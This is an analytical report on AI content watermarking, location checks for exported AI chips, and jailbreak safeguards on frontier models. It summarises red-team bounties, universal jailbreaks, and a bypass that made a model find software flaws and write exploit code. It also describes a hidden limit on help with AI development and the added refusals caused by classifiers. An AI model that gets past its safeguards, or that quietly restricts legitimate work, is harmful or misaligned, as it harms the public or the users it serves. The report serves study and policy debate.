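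Lasso sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems. But *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi) had reported similar shifts with two marking methods. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too much.

Lasso's result is surprising because it used the version of SynthID-Text that should leave each response's probabilities unchanged. That guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key at a time, which probably explains the result. Lasso found that the effects varied with the key and the model. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score, so a company could easily miss them.

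The remedy looks manageable. Verma and colleagues had the model write two to four marked answers and used a separate model to choose the best. This largely restored the original behaviour, and detection worked as well as before, but generating the extra answers takes more computing time. At the least, companies should test a model's refusals with the mark switched on and the real key in use, because people will attack the system in that form.

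### Missing detectors

On December 2, the day the transition period for older systems ended, EUobserver reported that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the kind of mark Claude now uses. Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

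Anthropic promised a detector in August. It is still in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some business customers. That list closely matches the groups to which the code guarantees unlimited free access. Ordinary readers cannot use the detector, but Anthropic offers everyone a free tool for checking file metadata.

Without a public detector, arguments about the mark are impossible to settle, though caution about releasing one is understandable because it would help opponents. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool that claimed to remove the mark had collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a post, CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, presented the tool as proof that people can defeat watermarks, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

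### Chinese and Californian rules

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, 11 months before the EU's. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that is, or may be, artificial. Readers therefore depend less on finding the right detector, though checking metadata doesn't help when a file has none. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

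California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, which poses the hardest technical problem. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detector. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested 13 companies' tools after the law took effect and concluded that they "need work". Companies thus found it hard to provide a useful detector on time even without having to cover text.

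### Whether marks need only work on ordinary users

Supporters of marking can answer many of these objections by saying that a mark only has to work on ordinary users, who won't bother to remove it. This answer has some merit, because most people who post an AI-generated picture aren't trying to fool anyone, and a mark that survives ordinary sharing could help a newsroom trace the picture.

Marks on AI-generated content are less reliable when somebody has a reason to hide that they used AI. The European Commission says that the rules address "risks of deception and manipulation", but people running frauds or propaganda campaigns have such a reason, as does a student who wants to pass off an AI-written essay as their own. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the mark out from the start. If readers come to expect marks on AI-generated text, unmarked propaganda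 may even look more trustworthy.

Marks meant only for cooperative users still have some value for images, whose metadata anyone can already check. For text, such marks would be useful only if ordinary readers had a detector they could use, and most do not. If the Commission thinks marks are meant only for cooperative users, it should say so in the code, which it must review at least every two years. Schools and courts would then know that a missing mark proves little about whether AI wrote a text. Before that review, signatories must make their detectors interoperable by February 2027.

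## Location checks for exported AI chips

A location check on an exported AI chip faces a better-equipped opponent than a watermark on AI-generated text does, because a smuggler has the chip itself and earns money by hiding where it is. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from detected smuggling. Chips often change hands several times before they reach the company that will use them, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert them.

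The Chip Security Act would make exporters show that their chips have stayed out of forbidden countries. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

### The bill from May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025. The original text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Two months later, a marked-up draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year.

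The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a further revision for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The main requirement changed as follows:

| Version | What an exported chip needs | Deadline after enactment | Reports to Commerce when a check fails |
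|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Required |
| March 2026 | Any approved mechanism, as far as practicable | 1 year | Required |
| June 2026 | Any approved mechanism, as far as Commerce's own study recommends | 1 year | Optional |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga did credit "industry feedback" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

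The June text lists the mechanisms that Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's replies
- anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

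Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it could also waive them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and met certain other conditions. The requirement could therefore lose much of its force without Congress voting to repeal it.

The June text does not require an outside security test, a bug bounty or publication of a mechanism's design. Commerce would have to consult security experts and academics, and its reports to Congress would be unclassified apart from an optional annex. But experts who comment on a description may miss flaws they would find by attacking a chip.

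Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which a threat model for smuggling needs. But the estimate is part of a study of possible improvements due two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms would already have been compulsory for a year.

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first report by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of December. That would leave 95 days between the proposed and final rules. NIST took comments on the draft AES standard for about as long, but researchers had already spent two years trying to break that cipher. Improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

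Rehman, who is not a lawyer, thinks these deadlines are much too long and wants Commerce to move faster. Rehman is also plainly right that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a dishonest owner can prepare for them. The right speed is harder to judge, since smuggling continues while Commerce waits, but mandating an untested mechanism early could give false comfort. Commerce could reduce this conflict by starting a red-team period as soon as the bill passes, without waiting for its proposed rules, and the June text does not prevent it from doing so.

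The final text may differ, since Congress was still preparing to release the defence package on December 4. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Act and two other chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed.

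### How ping-based verification works

A chip in a data centre can't simply report its satellite position. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often fail to get through the walls and that people can fake them. Ping-based verification uses the time a message takes to travel instead:

1. A landmark server, whose position the operator knows, sends the chip a fresh random number.
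2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so if the exchange takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

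This is an upper limit because many things can make a reply late but nothing can make it arrive before the signal has covered the distance. Cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign. A dishonest owner can also hold a reply back. A chip 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to answer, but a chip 2,000 km away can't answer over fibre in less than 20. A quick reply is thus strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow reply proves very little. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would allow 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply.)

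Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds over fibre. A server in Kuala Lumpur could therefore rule out China fairly easily. The check is much harder in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply.

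The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). With a single landmark, that accuracy requires a round trip of no more than 0.8 milliseconds. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all their circles, but accuracy still depends on nearby servers.

### Why the chip needs a secret

Timing alone shows only that some device near the landmark replied. The signature identifies the device as a particular chip, and the random number ensures that nobody prepared the reply in advance. If a second device had the same key, the server couldn't tell which had answered.

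The protocol can follow Kerckhoffs's principle, since everything except the key can be public. But the key sits in hardware that a smuggler may own, a problem DVD and Blu-ray players also had. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that adversaries with physical access could extract such keys and compromise the check.

Extracting a key that belongs to a single chip helps a smuggler hide only that chip, whereas one cracked player let people copy a film for everyone else. The strength of the check therefore depends on the cost per chip. As an illustration, if a chip sells for $30,000 and extracting its key costs $1,000, the check adds about 3% to the smuggler's costs. If extraction costs $20,000, the check adds two-thirds, and many smugglers would probably give up. However, a flaw in the software could let a smuggler deceive the server about many chips at once.

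The physical protection of a key is hard to renew once a customer has the chip. The June text would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This keeps costs down and allows a quick start, but the rule would rely on whatever key protection the chips already have.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is encouraging, but small tests can't show whether fingerprints would remain distinct among millions of chips, or whether someone could deliberately imitate one.

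### CSET's comparison of methods

The fullest assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner in October, they considered five categories:

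| Method | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Inspections of chips sent by mail | No |
| Inspections by video | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation | Only the ping-based kind |

The rejected methods included GPS and estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to. All of them fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The five categories do not include company attestations, although the June text would let Commerce accept them.

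The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified. For each scenario, they estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

This result supports choosing pings over inspections, but a simulation only shows what follows from a range of assumptions. Running it ten million times doesn't test whether a real smuggler can defeat the system. CSET concludes that the checks would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

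A ping can't recover or disable a smuggled chip. Its owner can disconnect it and claim that it has broken down or is in storage. The missing reply gives investigators a lead, but somebody still has to visit the site, so CSET recommends inspections as a supplement. Location checks also miss a Chinese company that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they should be. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses remote access.

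False alarms would make the leads less useful. Suppose a system checks a million chips a day, and 0.1% of the chips that haven't been smuggled fail to respond in time. Investigators would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, more than the estimated 600 chips a day that smugglers took to China. Flagging a chip only after it fails on several consecutive days would remove most of these false alarms, because network congestion is temporary and a smuggled chip would keep failing. This would not help much with a long outage, when thousands of chips in one building can stop responding at once.

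CSET recommends that Commerce first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and mandate a particular one only after a testing period. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands, and a government-certified third party to run the landmark servers. Using a third party addresses a conflict of interest, since a chip company that ran its own checks would be looking for evidence against its customers.

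### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had told him they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

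Foster wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not reply to requests for comment. But the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that Nvidia already offers customers an optional location monitoring service, which supports Foster's account.

The association's better point is that the location checks are untested. A company can show that they work with cooperative customers and still know little about whether they would stop smugglers. The European Commission made a similar mistake when it relied on pilot tests of its age verification app. The association could press for independent testers to try to defeat the checks before the deadline, and supporters of the bill would find that demand hard to refuse.

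The checks may also conflict with foreign law. A chip's reply to a landmark server reveals something about a customer's equipment, and some countries restrict what data may leave their territory. The June text directs Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws. Supporters say a ping need reveal very little, and the Heritage Foundation argues that a chip can confirm its location without sending any of its owner's data.

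### Nvidia, China and the Clipper comparison

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a backdoor at the time, and Beijing also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. Still, more than a year before the bill came close to passing, it had made the accusation easier to believe.

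Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that any deliberate way for outsiders to control a chip would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip as a lesson the industry had already learned. He accepted software for monitoring or finding devices if it was optional and the user controlled it.

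Clipper is a poor comparison for ping-based checks. Clipper let the government decrypt conversations with keys it had kept, while a ping reveals roughly where a chip is and gives the server no access to the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the software would be visible to the chip's owner, whereas a backdoor is hidden by definition. That is a sensible design, but the June text does not require companies to publish the software.

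Reber's fear of a kill switch has more basis. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), presented location checks as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips. It also suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. A customer in Riyadh or Jakarta could reasonably wonder whether location checks would lead to such controls.

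The bill does not prohibit kill switches, although supporters answer that it does. The June text says only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and the same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. If Congress means to rule out kill switches, it could do so in one plain sentence, and foreign customers would have a better reason to believe it.

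Clipper is a more useful warning about customers and testing. Jarvis and Martin found that fear of losing foreign customers did most to defeat key escrow. The same fear is behind the waiver in the June text, and Beijing encourages that fear. In July 2026 it denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The argument about lost customers is probably weaker this time, because buyers in the 1990s could replace Clipper with cheap software but have no such easy substitute for the best AI chips. That could change if Chinese chips improve.

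The public debate about location checks for AI chips has mostly concerned whether they would enable spying on customers. Critics have spent much less time on whether the checks would detect smuggling. A review that covered only spying would repeat the mistake of Clipper's reviewers, who in 1993 examined the cipher that protected users but not the checksum that enforced the policy.

### Fleet Intelligence

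Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres. Customers install a program, called an agent, which collects information about their chips and sends it to an Nvidia service. The agent is open source, so customers can check what it collects. It can read data from a chip but not change the chip's settings.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (cloud companies specialising in AI computing) outside the United States to adopt the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Faisal notes that the software can track processors for US government audits. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling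 computers with Nvidia chips into China.

These customers can't buy the chips without accepting the software, so for them it no longer fits Reber's description of an acceptable tool. Nvidia has imposed by contract something close to what it had opposed in law, much as film studios imposed copy protection on the makers of disc players. A contract is easier to change than a statute if testers find a flaw, but Nvidia can also drop the requirement at any time.

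The open code only partly answers the Chinese regulator's question. An outsider can read the agent's code and confirm that it contains no remote switch, but the chip and much of the software that runs inside it remain closed. A dishonest owner can also modify the agent, because its code is open and it runs on the owner's machine. The government should therefore trust only the parts of the agent's reports that the chip itself has signed, and those signatures are reliable only if the key stays secret.

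### Hardware that rivals could inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes a more ambitious system, flexHEG, which aims to make the whole mechanism open to inspection. Its two main parts are a separate "guarantee processor", which monitors an AI chip's activity and can enforce rules about it, and a secure enclosure around both the processor and the chip, which detects or resists tampering. Owners could use flexHEG to prove, without revealing the model or its data, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, for example.

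Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source and auditable. They argue that no government will rely on a closed device made by a rival, even if the maker repeatedly denies having a backdoor. China raised this problem with Nvidia. If both governments can examine the complete design, neither has to trust the other's account of what it does. The governments could also agree in advance on whose signatures an update would need, so that neither could change the rules alone.

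Publishing a design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it. Inspectors would have to take random chips apart and compare them with the plans. If a maker had secretly altered a fraction *f* of its chips, and inspectors could always recognise an altered one, the chance of missing them all in a sample of *n* would be

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. But a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so inspectors would be far from certain to recognise a small malicious change in a chip they sampled. The sample could also miss an altered batch sent to one important customer if it was taken elsewhere.

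FlexHEG would be much more intrusive than a ping, because its processor could block a forbidden computation. Reber objected to something close to this, although with FlexHEG the owner would know the rules beforehand. FlexHEG would also need new hardware, so a government could not introduce it under the June text's approach of using chips much as they are.

The proposal remains largely a design. Petrie and colleagues themselves call it technically challenging, and nobody appears to have subjected a complete flexHEG to a public attack. Work on individual parts is further along. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting method could help inspectors confirm that a chip is the one they registered, but it has passed only small tests. Location checks are much closer to use, since Nvidia has already deployed monitoring software and Congress may soon give Commerce a year to choose its mechanisms.

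## Safeguards against misuse of frontier AI models

Location checks are meant to keep AI chips away from certain buyers, but almost anyone with an internet connection can use frontier AI models, the most capable ones available. Developers therefore have to control what people can do with these models. The main worry is that someone with little training could use one to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into computers.

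A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons, so within that field the model behaves almost as if it had no safeguards.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built its filters:

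1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden topics and similar harmless ones. One version forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safeguards writes many examples of both kinds. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety.
3. The developers train one filter on requests and another on answers.

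The output filter works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates

p(the whole answer will be harmful | the tokens so far)

and stops the answer once that probability passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

If two filters each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But an attacker can design a prompt to beat both at once, so up to 10% could get through. Anthropic therefore has further layers of defense. It says it pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks, and has prepared several ways to respond quickly.

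None of these safeguards works well for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters. Developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers can require a company to have a safeguard, to test it, or to publish the results. A company can meet one of these duties and still leave the public poorly protected. For example, it could meet the duty to publish by honestly reporting that its filters are weak.

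| Law | Have safeguards | Test them | Publish results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Yes, enough to keep the risk acceptable | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed to limit the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Those promised in the company's own framework | As the framework provides | Summaries for each new frontier model |

The AI Act's duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, separate from the code on marking AI-generated content, explains how to comply. A company that signs the chapter decides how much risk is acceptable and reports to the Commission's AI Office on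 how its safeguards keep each model within that limit. The code requires safeguards to be robust enough under attack, but leaves the company to propose how robust is enough.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a company that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments to meet. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any.

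The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

None of these laws sets a pass mark, such as the number of hours of expert attack that a filter must withstand. A mandate to protect a model against misuse is therefore much vaguer than a mandate to use AES encryption.

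### Early tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic first tested its filters through a private bounty run by HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's figure of 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, and almost certainly more than 3,000.

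Testers had to get a safeguarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Graders compared each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards. No tester got all ten answers at even half the detail of the unrestricted model, and none got more than six at a similar level of detail.

One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it had benefited from a bug in the surrounding software that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers need to attack the whole system as well as the filter, advice that would also have helped Clipper's reviewers.

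Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a partial one could also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue for this requirement because a novice needs help with most steps of a long process and can't tell when an answer is wrong. That is a sensible threat model for novices, but a partial jailbreak might be enough for a trained chemist who needed help with only two of ten steps.

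The bounty also tested an early version that refused many more requests than later ones. A later version, whose filters Anthropic built from a smaller language model, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would refuse an extra 380,000, nearly all of them presumably false positives.

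Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and that four teams earned a total of $55,000. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two with several separate jailbreaks.

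The public thus did in about a week what invited testers had failed to do in two months. The two tests used different questions and probably different settings, so this doesn't prove that openness made the difference. But a company that had stopped after the private bounty would have been overconfident in its filters. Beating the filters also took a lot of work, and on a live service a company can close an account that keeps triggering them.

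Anthropic soon began another bounty on an updated version, with rewards of up to $25,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, which HackerOne's testers, the British and American government institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI attacked.

### Bounties and government tests in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with its strongest safeguards yet. SC Media summarises the tests described in the model's documentation. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. At 100 attempts an hour, testers were probably using software or trying quick variations. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found nothing, while other outside partners found a handful of jailbreaks.

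OpenAI reveals much less. Since July 2025 it has run bounties for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set testers ten questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, but didn't disclose in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anybody had won. The higher reward could mean that nobody had succeeded, or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted more reports.

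The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, usually without naming them in its results. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

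FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four named models under identical conditions. The testing software combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

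| Tester | Model | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed model, biology | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Another, released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot, hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.5, all fields tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
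| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at over $14,000 |

The best safeguards have improved, and the main reason seems to be that companies worked on them. Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives further evidence in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological weapons but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

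These measurements are rough. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and a novice would need longer than his team, which has practised for years. FAR.AI based its prices on a low-effort attacker, warns that experts could find many more ways past the safeguards, and doesn't certify any model as secure. It had also helped test Anthropic's filters before ranking them against competitors' products, which gave it useful experience but also a connection to one of the companies.

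An attacker who fails on one model can try another. If all four models were equally able to help, the attacker's cost would be $58 even if Fable 5 were ten times harder to break. Strong safeguards matter most when the best-protected model can do something the others cannot, and that advantage doesn't last. The UK institute cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. It argues that safeguards on the leading models can still give society time to prepare, for example by strengthening its defences, before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

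A dollar figure for jailbreaks also leaves out false positives, since a model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

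### The order against Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

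The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company complied but called the order disproportionate. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. No law had required Anthropic to block what the Amazon researchers found, but the order gave it a strong reason to do so.

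Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had set the filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it regards the bypass as falling within that margin. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new filters and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is the company's own account of a dispute in which it lost nearly three weeks of business.

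Anthropic would have been in a better position if it had published a detailed threat model at launch. It explained which hacking-related requests the filters should block only after restoring access. It sorted requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use", and benign uses such as debugging. NIST also did not explain how much evasion it had been willing to accept until Blaze had published the flaw in Clipper.

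The company also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question scores zero overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

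On this scale, a jailbreak becomes less serious whenever other tools catch up, whereas an attack that recovers a cipher's key in 2^38 operations still takes 2^38 operations after a rival publishes a weaker cipher. Lowering the rating makes sense as a measure of harm, but it also gives companies an excuse, because the comparison includes other AI models. If hacking help costs $24 on the most poorly protected model, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5, a company with better filters could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little harm. The scale would be more useful to governments if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

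Anthropic fixed the flaw faster than anyone could fix one in a chip or a disc. Within three weeks, it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in the other direction, which reduced the number of biology questions the system handed to a less capable model by about 85%.

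Each update to a safeguard makes earlier test results partly out of date. The AES encryption standard has not changed since 2001, so 25 years of failed attacks are all evidence that it is secure, whereas Fable 5's filters changed twice in two months. A regulator who relies on a test of a frequently updated safeguard has to know which version the testers attacked and what has changed since.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards for testing before release. Such tests would settle disputes better than an emergency order, but the promise is voluntary.

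### What testers can publish

Anyone who breaks a candidate cipher can publish the whole attack, but publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons, or the answers it produces, could hurt people. A New York Times article reprinted in The Star describes the UK AI Security Institute's team getting instructions for a lethal mixture from one AI system, but withholds the system's name for safety. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

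Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge disputes. After a researcher publicised an apparent bypass of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek. Readers can't check this without seeing the outputs, but nobody should publish them if the researcher was right.

OpenAI's bounty has the strictest terms. Its confidentiality agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The music industry also paid testers to keep quiet in 2000, though OpenAI has a much better reason to keep prompts secret. It has less reason to hide how many people tried to break the safeguards, for how long, and whether any succeeded. Anthropic published this information for its 2025 tests without showing attackers what to do. A law that required companies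 to publish results could require the same information, along with the version tested and the definition of success, and have companies send the details to a government institute.

Anthropic has also tried hiding a safeguard completely. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier AI models without telling users. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After users protested, it made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reposted by frb in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time.

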